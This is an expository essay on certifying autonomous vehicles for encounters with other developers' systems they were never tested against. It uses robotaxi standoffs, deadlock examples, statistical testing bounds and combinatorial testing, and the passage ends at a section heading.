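# Certifying the safety of autonomous systems for interactions they were never tested against

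## Certification and the problem of unseen encounters

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless taxis and uncrewed aircraft, vessels and weapons. Different developers build and test these machines separately, but the machines share streets, airspace and water. Before a machine enters service, somebody has to judge whether it is acceptably safe, relying heavily on tests. But no developer can test its machine against every other machine it will meet, partly because some don't exist yet.

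In a small example from Austin, Texas, on about 25 October 2026, a bystander filmed three driverless taxis from different companies blocking one another in a narrow street with cars parked along both sides. They were a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab, which Tesla had launched in the city in September. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") gives the fullest account of the clip. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, with the Cybercab stuck behind a car at the kerb and the Waymo in the middle of the road. The Zoox came from the opposite direction and came face to face with the Waymo. It reversed a little at a time until a parked vehicle blocked it from behind. The Waymo crept after it, although by then there was room to steer past. The clip ends before the jam clears.

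Other accounts differ in the details. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* gives the date and adds that the Waymo had just gone around a stopped Cybercab and that a Formula 1 race had filled the streets with taxis. A post on a Chinese portal, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says it was the Cybercab that reversed. None of these reports includes a company statement or establishes a cause.

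In an earlier meeting of this kind, in July 2025, a Tesla and a Waymo faced each other at a narrow opening in Austin for about five minutes until the Tesla gave way, according to Thompson (2025) in *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. On 4 November 2026, Alvarez (2026) reported a later one in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, in which a Cybercab was caught between two Waymos, with the one in front facing it nose to nose. According to the Cybercab's passenger, the Waymo in front had turned into the wrong lane.

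Copies of one maker's system can also fail together. In San Francisco on 6 December 2025, two Waymos touched during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, and a third could not get by. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes the company calling it minor contact at low speed. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived.

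People film jams and post them, so clips like these don't show how often such meetings go wrong. Tesla has published clips of meetings that went well. Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026) describes a Tesla stopping abruptly while a Waymo swings wide into its lane, and another braking at night for a car from Avride, a smaller competitor. Tesla picked that footage to go with its own safety report, so it doesn't show a rate either. These meetings will become more frequent. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) puts Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles in Texas at 42 in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months.

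### What certification claims

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An acceptably safe system may still have some accidents. The decision covers only the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) for which the developer designed it. A driverless taxi's domain might be central Austin, on roads with limits up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, with no standing water, so its certification would not apply on a flooded street.

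The evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new United Nations rules for automated driving, describes the safety case as the manufacturer's way of showing that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

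Part of a hypothetical safety case claims that an autonomous car can get past oncoming traffic in streets too narrow for two cars. The evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters and 200 on a test track, all without contact. The argument assumes, perhaps without anyone having written it down, that oncoming traffic will behave roughly as it did in those 10,200 encounters. If every encounter involved a human driver or a model of one, the argument holds for human drivers. It may also hold for another autonomous vehicle, such as a Zoox, but the evidence doesn't show that.

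In the United States, carmakers declare their own vehicles compliant with federal vehicle standards, without prior federal approval. Tesla has done so for the Cybercab, and Zoox tried it in 2022, which led to a regulatory stand-off of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Their compliance was debatable because the vehicles have no human controls. That question is separate from how a Cybercab behaves when it meets a Waymo. States set their own conditions for driverless services. California requires permits, and its regulators temporarily suspended Cruise's in late 2023 after a collision, as InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* reports. Texas requires companies to register with the state and draw up emergency plans with local police, according to Texas Public Radio.

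The word "tested" also covers several methods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists the three basic types of testing at Waymo as simulation, closed course and public road. The UN rules call for the same mixture, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises them. The types differ in which other road users the car can meet. A simulation can contain any road user that somebody has modelled. On a closed course, the other drivers are usually staff following instructions. A competitor's real car appears without being arranged only on the public road, where the developer controls neither the timing nor the situation. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it tested narrow-street meetings by all three methods even if it never arranged one with another company's car.

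### Three gaps between the test and the road

Tests of an autonomous system may miss a condition, an interaction partner or a software version, and each gap calls for a different remedy.

Untested conditions are the most familiar kind of gap in testing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars running into situations that "they have no script to handle" as the company expands to more cities. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes two problems that led to recalls, Zoox vehicles failing to identify smoke and Waymos driving into flooded streets. A developer can close this kind of gap alone. Once it knows that floods matter, it can model water, flood a test track, or narrow the operational design domain to exclude standing water.

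An unseen partner is a system that another system did not meet in development or testing. They may meet in ordinary conditions, such as on a street with parked cars on both sides. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the Austin clip, Herger (2026) attributes the problem to training: developers prepared robotaxis for erratic human drivers, and the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is one observer's interpretation, but it is plausible. A developer can't close this gap alone, because it needs the other company's system or a faithful model of it. Adding "other automated vehicles" to the operational design domain doesn't help much, because the phrase covers every policy anyone might put on the road.

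A policy is the rule, programmed or learned, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. Two cars can differ in what they observe as much as in how they act. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox add radar and a laser-based sensor (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Policies also change with each software release, which opens the third gap. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described San Francisco Waymos, once known for extreme caution, zigzagging between lanes and pulling away the moment a light turned green. A competitor that had tuned its car to the cautious Waymos would have tuned it to behavior that was no longer on the road. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, told KTVU that engineers can patch the software and then update the whole fleet immediately. He meant this as a strength, and it is one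 for repairing a known fault, but it also means that all the cars in a fleet can start behaving differently overnight toward the other systems they meet.

For this reason a pairing has to mean two systems, each identified by developer and software version, so "Waymo with Zoox" is too coarse. Axios lists five developers on Austin's streets. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are operating there, while Avride and a company called ADMT are testing. Even if every Waymo switches to a new release at the same instant, that release creates five untried pairings, four with the other developers' current versions and one with itself.

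### Why a scripted partner is not enough

An encounter is a stretch of time in which the actions of two or more systems affect each other. The "each other" is what many tests leave out. Suppose a developer tests car A against an oncoming vehicle B that follows a script. Write $x_A(t)$ and $x_B(t)$ for their positions along the street at step $t$, $o_A(t)$ for everything A's sensors have registered so far, and $\pi_A$ for A's policy, which turns those observations into a movement. Then

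$$x_A(t+1) = x_A(t) + \pi_A(o_A(t)),$$

and the script supplies $x_B(t)$ for every $t$ before the test begins. If A brakes, B carries on as before; if A creeps forward, B still carries on as before. The test shows how A responds to one particular motion. A hundred scripts show how it responds to a hundred. Replaying a recorded drive has the same limit, however realistic the recording, because the recorded car can't answer anything that A does differently this time.

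With two live systems there is a second equation,

$$x_B(t+1) = x_B(t) + \pi_B(o_B(t)),$$

and $o_B(t)$ contains A's movements, just as $o_A(t)$ contains B's. Each action changes what the other system observes next, and so what it does next. The two policies together produce the path, which may resemble none of the hundred scripts. Putting a human driver or a responsive model in B's place does restore the loop, but it is then a loop between A and that human or that model. Some simulations run several real driving policies at once, which comes closer, for the policies that the tester can obtain.

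### Two policies on a one-lane road

Two policies that pass their own tests can fail together. In a toy example, car A is driving east and car B west on a street with parked cars on both sides, room for one car between them and an occasional gap at the kerb.

- A's policy: move forward 5 metres if the lane ahead is empty, or if the oncoming car has given ground since the last step. Otherwise stay.
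- B's policy: reverse 5 metres if the oncoming car has moved forward since the last step and there is room behind. Otherwise move forward 5 metres if the lane ahead is empty. Otherwise stay.

A and B both do well with human drivers. When a driver meets A, the driver pulls into a gap and A drives through. When a driver meets B, B backs off, the driver pulls into the next gap, and B comes forward past them. Each developer could repeat its trial a thousand times and succeed every time.

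Now A and B meet with 10 metres between their bumpers. A delivery van has stopped in the lane behind B, leaving B 15 metres to reverse. A has just arrived, so B acts first.

| Step | What happens | A's front bumper (m) | B's front bumper (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A arrives | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | B reverses | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | A advances | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | B reverses | 5 | 20 | 15 |
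| 4 | A advances | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | B reverses as far as the van | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 6 | A advances | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 7 | B has no room and stays | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | B has given no more ground, so A stays | 15 | 25 | 10 |

Every later step is the same as step 8. Neither car has malfunctioned. The cars can pass each other here only if one pulls aside, and neither policy includes that move. In both sets of trials, the human pulled aside. Two copies of A would get stuck immediately, each waiting for the other to yield, and two copies of B would get stuck after some initial backing up. Changing only A, so that it pulls into a gap after waiting ten seconds, would clear the road. But if both developers make the same change, both cars may pull in together, find the lane empty, come out together and meet again.

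The example was designed to resemble the Austin clip, but it doesn't establish what happened there, and other explanations also fit the clip. World Journal reports one commenter's guess that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its back and so behaved as if it were following traffic. The guess isn't absurd, since Zoox vehicles can travel in either direction without turning round, according to Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

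Real cars contain simple-sounding rules that fail with a particular kind of vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns a Waymo feature meant to keep its cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A Waymo that had yielded to a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, if the software judged that the Waymo might be in the bus's way. Getting out of the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to move, but other vehicles need to stay stopped when a school bus has its lights flashing.

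### Collision and deadlock

In the table, the gap never falls below 10 metres. A test that checked only for contact would have passed the encounter at every step, even though the street stayed permanently blocked. A collision is physical contact, such as that between the two Waymos in San Francisco or between two US Navy drone boats during a trial in 2025. A deadlock is a state in which each system waits for another and none can proceed. Strictly, a deadlock doesn't end by itself, so a short stand-off may not qualify. Miami New Times describes two Waymos that stood motionless at an intersection in Miami Beach for seconds before one turned right. The five-minute meeting of July 2025 is harder to classify, because viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in.

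Computer scientists call the absence of collisions a safety property (something bad never happens) and the absence of deadlock a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The two need different evidence. A test will detect a collision if it is running when the collision happens. No finite test can show that a wait will last forever, so the tester has to choose a limit, say 60 seconds, and count any longer wait as a failure.

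The simplest way for a car to avoid most collisions is to stop whenever it is unsure, but this also tends to produce deadlocks. According to InsideEVs, a Waymo in a state it can't recover from comes to a controlled stop, called a minimal risk condition, while remote staff review its sensor feeds. They can suggest a route but cannot steer, and if that fails, the company may send a crew. This works well for one car on a wide road, but when several cars are in a narrow street, each one that stops is an obstacle to the rest.

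Autonomous vehicles can cause harm by blocking roads, even without a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The power cut caused this failure, not an encounter with an unfamiliar system, but such an encounter could also leave vehicles blocking a road. Certifying that an encounter between two systems is safe therefore requires showing both that they won't touch and that they will keep moving.

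## How many encounters there are and how much evidence each needs

The jam in the one-lane example came from two policies and one arrangement of parked cars. To rule out such failures across a whole city, an assessor would have to know how many other combinations can occur and how many trials without a failure each one needs before the results provide much evidence of safety.

### Counting pairings

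Suppose that ten developers operate in one region and that each has four software versions on the road at once, because it updates its fleet in stages or runs several generations of vehicle. That makes 40 systems. The first can meet 40 partners, counting copies of itself. The second adds 39 pairings that the first didn't already account for, the third adds 38, and so on:

$$40 + 39 + \dots + 1 = \frac{40 \times 41}{2} = 820.$$

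For three vehicles, the same kind of count gives $40 \times 41 \times 42 / 6 = 11{,}480$ triples. Tests of pairs can miss failures that occur only with three vehicles. In the one-lane example, car B got stuck because a van stood behind it. Otherwise, B would have reversed to the junction and let A out. A third autonomous vehicle following B could have blocked it just as the van did, and no test of A and B alone would have revealed that.

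The list of pairings also goes out of date. When a developer replaces one of its versions, the new version creates 40 untested pairings. If all ten developers replace one version in the same month, only the 465 pairings among the 30 unchanged systems remain, and the other 355 are new.

### Counting situations

Each pairing can begin in many ways. Four numbers roughly describe a vehicle's state: its position along the street, its position across the street, its speed and its direction. If a tester divides each into 20 bins, one vehicle has $20^4 = 160{,}000$ possible states. Two vehicles have $20^8$, or 25.6 billion, and three have $20^{12}$, or about 4 quadrillion. A simulator that ran a thousand encounters a second would need about 300 days to try every starting state for one pairing and about 130,000 years for one triple.

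The bins are also coarse, since each of the 20 on a 100-metre street is 5 metres long, roughly the length of a car. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the two-vehicle count by 256. The four numbers leave out pedestrians, weather and anything the software has stored in memory. In the one-lane example, both policies reacted to what the other car had done since the last step, so the same positions and speeds could lead to different moves.

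Testers may not need to try every combination of variables if most failures depend on only a few at a time, and covering arrays rely on this idea. In model checking, a program tries to explore every state that a mathematical model of a system can reach, looking for forbidden ones. Each added component multiplies the number of states, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. Defence analysts raise the same difficulty about teams of autonomous weapons.

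Two standard remedies, abstraction and symmetry, help somewhat by reducing the number of states to check. Abstraction merges states whose differences shouldn't matter. If a street is uniform along its length, the checker can store the distance between the cars instead of each car's position, which removes one of the eight variables and cuts 25.6 billion states to about 1.3 billion. But someone has to judge correctly which differences don't matter. In the one-lane example, an abstraction that kept only the distance would have left out the van, and with it the cause of the jam. Symmetry helps only in the 40 of 820 pairings where both cars run the same software. Swapping those cars changes nothing, so the checker can skip about half the states.

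A computer could in principle finish checking a finite grid of any size, but real vehicles move continuously while their software switches between modes such as driving and yielding. A model that combines the two is called a hybrid automaton. The basic safety question about it, known as reachability, is whether it can ever get from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one, such as contact. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that no algorithm can answer this question for every hybrid automaton, even within some very simple classes. One such class is timed automata with a single stopwatch added. A timed automaton has a finite number of modes and some clocks that all run at the same speed, and a stopwatch is a clock that it can pause and restart.

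Mitra outlines the proof for a related class of automata in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*. These automata can simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can still run any program. An algorithm that always settled reachability could therefore determine whether any given program eventually halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it may still be possible to prove that two particular cars never touch. An engineer can limit the question to the next 60 seconds, or compute a region that is certain to be larger than the set of reachable positions and show that even this region contains no contact. Henzinger and colleagues also found an algorithm for a class of systems in which a variable is reset to a fresh value whenever the rule for its speed of change switches. This class excludes a car that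 switches from driving forward to reversing, because its position isn't reset.

### The rule of three

Since nobody can try every state, testers sample. Suppose a tester draws encounters for one pairing at random, from the same mixture that the two systems will meet in service, and counts a failure whenever the cars touch or wait for more than 60 seconds. Let $q$ be the unknown probability of failure per encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

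$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is almost exactly $-q$, which leaves

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence means a failure-free run of that length would happen at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were higher than the bound. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is safe enough.

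The hypothetical safety case in the previous section rested on 10,200 encounters without a failure. By the rule of three, they put the failure probability below about 1 in 3,400, and only for the kind of partner that took part. A target of one in a million requires 3 million failure-free encounters. Even at that rate, a fleet with a million such encounters a day would average one failure a day. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million encounters. Testing all 820 pairings to this target without a failure would take about 2.5 billion encounters in total, and testing all 11,480 triples would take about 34 billion.

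Simulating 2.5 billion short encounters may be feasible. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. Getting what the simulations require is harder. Each developer in the example owns four of the 40 systems and would need the other 36 from its competitors. It would also need to know how such vehicles typically meet, so that it could sample encounters in realistic proportions. Aviation has encounter models for this purpose, but they are built from records of real air traffic, and no records exist for a pairing that has never occurred.

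### Pooling the pairings

An assessor who treats all 820 pairings as one population needs fewer encounters than one who tests each pairing separately. The total is 3 million, or about 3,660 per pairing, but a result with no failures bounds only the average failure probability at one in a million. Suppose 819 pairings never fail and the last one fails once in 1,220 encounters. The average is still one in a million, and there is a 5% chance that all 3,660 tests of the bad pairing find no failures. The average may be good enough for forecasting a city's accidents, but it isn't evidence that any particular pairing meets the target.

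A more modest version pools only the four versions of each developer's software. That leaves 55 pairings of developers and 165 million encounters. Pooling them this way assumes that releases don't much change how a car deals with others, and the San Francisco Waymos whose driving went from timid to assertive are a counterexample.

Pooling evidence from different products assumes that the products are similar. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask whether a new product belongs to the population from which the evidence came. They could list obvious signs of similarity, such as the same developer, tools and application, but they found no convincing way to measure it. Similarity is harder to judge for software than for bridges or engines, because software fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much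 of some known stress.

They also calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The same formula gives a rough estimate for pairings. If 20 randomly chosen pairings have all met the target, the chance that the next one does is 21/22, about 95%, and the assessor should still expect about 36 of the 800 untested pairings to miss it. The estimate is rough because the formula treats the pairings as independent trials, but each system takes part in 40 of them.

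*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes and criticises a more careful form of pooling that some assessors in the nuclear industry use. The assessor assumes that the systems' failure rates come from one common distribution, though the rates themselves may differ, and learns the shape of that distribution from the older systems. But the assessor has to state beliefs about every shape the distribution might have, and the older systems still have to be relevant to the new one. Identical systems in identical surroundings meet that condition, but two cars that rival companies have designed around different sensors are far from meeting it.

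### Older arguments about the limits of testing

Aviation engineers were familiar with numbers of this size long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

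Butler and Finelli examined whether repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement could shorten the wait. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate had fallen steeply with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running time, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

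Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean run predicts. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing has a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for a further time $t$ without failing. When $t = t_0$, this is one half. So 3 million clean encounters would give such an observer only even odds that the next 3 million will also be clean.

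*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to cars. It concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries before release, because developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Its best-known figure, 275 million miles without a death, comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

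Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars would drive in about 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked why they assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. Waymo's recent mileage partly supports his point. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026, and at that pace it would drive 275 million miles in less than two years. But Waymo drove these miles on public roads with paying passengers, so they can show that releasing the cars was sound only after the fact, when the software has already changed.

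### Starting from prior evidence

Before the first road test, an assessor already has evidence from design reviews, simulations and proofs about parts of the software. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then revise it as results come in. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the answer unintentionally optimistic.

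Zhao and colleagues work with conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. Very many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required bound $q$ is then at least about

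$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-q)^n}.$$

This amounts to considering only two possible systems, one that meets the goal and one that barely misses the requirement, and running trials until the second is no longer plausible.

In their example, the requirement is to match human drivers' death rate, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it meets the requirement, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. With a somewhat stricter requirement and one death, the assessor needs 3.9 billion miles under this method, compared with 1.15 billion under an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior.

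The same formula works for encounters. With a requirement of one failure in a million, a goal of one in 100 million and 90% prior confidence, each pairing needs about 750,000 clean encounters instead of 3 million, and the 820 pairings need about 620 million. The 90% has to be justified, however. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify more thoroughly than a learned policy. That is a reasonable basis for confidence about collisions but a poor one for deadlock, which stopping tends to cause. For an unseen partner, another company also holds half of the knowledge needed to justify the prior.

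### What a software update does to the evidence

On a strict reading, evidence from an old version doesn't count for a new one. Replacing one of the 40 systems therefore means collecting new evidence for 40 pairings, or 120 million encounters at 3 million each. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault may be. This answers developers who object that the new version is the old one with some faults removed. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

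Conservative Bayesian inference allows something in between. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death and ask how many miles version B must drive, given the assessor's confidence that B is no worse. The first two columns of the table give their answers, and the other two convert them to encounters, for a target of one failure in a million.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles without a death | New clean encounters per pairing | For 40 pairings |
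|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 210,000 | about 8 million |
| 80% | 170 million | about 1.9 million | about 74 million |

A 1% doubt about the update requires driving more than a quarter of the original mileage. In the last row, version B needs more miles than version A did, even though A's record counts in B's favour. This is because the assessor was 90% confident from the start that A met its ambitious goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. It takes a lot of driving to dispel the one-in-five chance that B is worse.

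An assessor might use what is known about the old software's reliability as the prior for the new version, then add test results. Littlewood and colleagues show that the answer will be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is better.

A change of surroundings weakens old evidence in much the same way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers the same vehicle moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In the paper's example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds progressively less evidence. The paper leaves software updates to future work. For a new partner, the ratio could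 easily be worse than eight to one, because there is nothing comparable to weather records to support the claim that a Zoox is no harder to deal with than a human driver.

### Why fleet mileage says little about other robots

Most of the traffic a robotaxi meets is human. If autonomous vehicles make up a share $p$ of the traffic and vehicles mix at random, the chance that both vehicles in an encounter are autonomous is $p^2$. That is one encounter in 10,000 at a share of 1%, and one in 25 at 20%. A 20-fold increase in the share therefore makes robot-to-robot encounters 400 times as large a proportion of the total.

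For a single robotaxi fleet, 1% of encounters are with other autonomous vehicles, so a fleet that has had 100 million encounters has had a million of this kind. Spread evenly over 40 partner systems, that is 25,000 per pairing. Even if every encounter went well and no version changed in the meantime, the rule of three would only bound the failure rate at about 1 in 8,300, which is 120 times the one-in-a-million target.

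A fleet can also have a good overall record despite a poor record with other robots. Suppose that encounters with other autonomous vehicles fail ten times as often as encounters with human drivers. If they make up 1% of all encounters, they raise the fleet's total failure rate by 9%, which would be hard to tell from chance. At 20%, the total rate is 2.8 times what it would be with human drivers only, even though the software is no worse than before.

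Robotaxis don't mix at random, though. They gather in city centres, at airports and around events such as Austin's Formula 1 race. If robotaxis make up 1% of a city's traffic but are all concentrated in a tenth of that traffic, their local share is 10%, and the city has ten times as many robot-to-robot encounters as random mixing predicts. Clustering also determines which robots meet. Waymos had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix by the end of 2025, according to an Arizona news report, *Data* (2026). But ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* describes Waymo as the only robotaxi operator there. Those miles may include many encounters between two Waymos, but they provide little if any evidence about how a Waymo interacts with another company's robotaxi.

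### What the crash records contain

Mileage is good evidence of a fleet's overall safety, and Waymo's general record is good. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, after 219 in 2025 and 69 in 2024, but most were minor and the fleet had grown. Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six. Waymo claims that it drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a crash that caused serious or fatal injury, and that human drivers would have been expected to have 11 over the same distance. By the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to 3, so the claim, if accurate, supports a rate of at most about a quarter of the human one.

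Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers are inexact. According to *Data*, Waymo has 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, against 1.98 for an average driver. ABC15 reports a different analysis, with 0.47 against 1.24. Waymo's rate is lower in both, but the two rates for human drivers in Phoenix differ by more than a third. Engadget cites an insurance-funded research institute that found Waymo had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year. It also notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers while they were being introduced in Austin.

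An assessor of encounters between autonomous vehicles would need to know how many times each pairing met and how many of those meetings went wrong. The crash figures are not broken down by pairing. Of the 186 crashes in Los Angeles County, 149 involved a passenger vehicle, 11 a heavy truck and two a first responder's vehicle. There is no category for autonomous vehicles, so the 149 could include a collision with a Zoox. Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes sorts them mainly by how they happened. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

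Even a separate count of crashes between robotaxis would need careful reading, because it could include cases where another vehicle pushed one robotaxi into another. On the morning of 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them at speed. According to Waymo, as reported in The Machine Record's summary of local reports, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026), the impact pushed the first Waymo into the next lane, where it struck the second. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. The police investigation was still open, but a police sergeant said in *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* that speed appeared to have been a factor.

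The two robotaxis touched, but neither had responded to the other. The crash would probably have gone much the same way if either one had been a parked van. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports a similar earlier crash in nearby Tempe on 18 January, when a driver ran a red light and hit another car, and both cars slid into two Waymos.

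A vehicle can also contribute to a crash without being hit. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways strayed onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. A car that swerved around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If the car that swerved had been another robotaxi, this would have been an interaction failure between two autonomous systems, but a search for collisions between robotaxis would have missed it. That search would also miss every stand-off in which the cars never touched, but it would return the Phoenix crash.

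## Combinatorial testing

Random sampling of encounters takes millions of trials, and most of them resemble one another. Combinatorial testing takes far fewer, because a tester chooses the trials so that every combination of a chosen number of conditions, two or more, occurs at least once. This works well if most failures depend on only a few conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US measurement institute NIST, explains the method and the evidence behind it.

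### From parameters to tests

The tester first lists the parameters, which are the things that can differ from one encounter to the next, and gives each a few values. For the narrow street with parked cars, the list might be:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Developer of the eastbound car | five developers |
| Developer of the westbound car | the same five |
| Distance at which the cars first see each other | 10, 20 or 40 m |
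| Vehicle behind the westbound car | none or a van |
| Distance to that vehicle | 15 m, 30 m or not applicable |
| Nearest gap at the kerb | none, north side or south side |
| Light | day, dusk or night |

These values make 4,050 combinations, but half are impossible, because a van must have a distance and a missing van can't have one. The tester enters such exclusions as constraints before generating tests. Deleting the impossible tests afterwards would also lose possible combinations that only those tests cover. In one of the guide's examples, removing two tests that put Internet Explorer on the wrong operating system would also remove the only test of Linux with a newer internet protocol.

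A t-way combination is one choice of values for t of the parameters, so "dusk, with a van behind" is a two-way combination. A program then generates a covering array, a set of tests that contains every t-way combination at least once. Finding the smallest array is NP-hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Practical tools therefore produce arrays that are nearly as small. On this street, 25 tests are enough to cover every two-way combination, and fewer would not be, because the two developer parameters alone have 25 combinations. The tester then runs each test and judges the result by a rule such as "no contact, and no wait longer than 60 seconds".

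The tester also has to choose t. Suppose two of the five developers use policies A and B from the one-lane example. Two copies of A get stuck as soon as they meet, and the 25 tests always include that meeting. But A eastbound and B westbound get stuck only if something, such as a van, blocks B's retreat, so this is a three-way failure. The 25 tests include only one meeting of A eastbound with B westbound, and that test may not include the van. A three-way array must include a test with all three, but it needs at least 75 tests here.

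### Why the number of tests stays small

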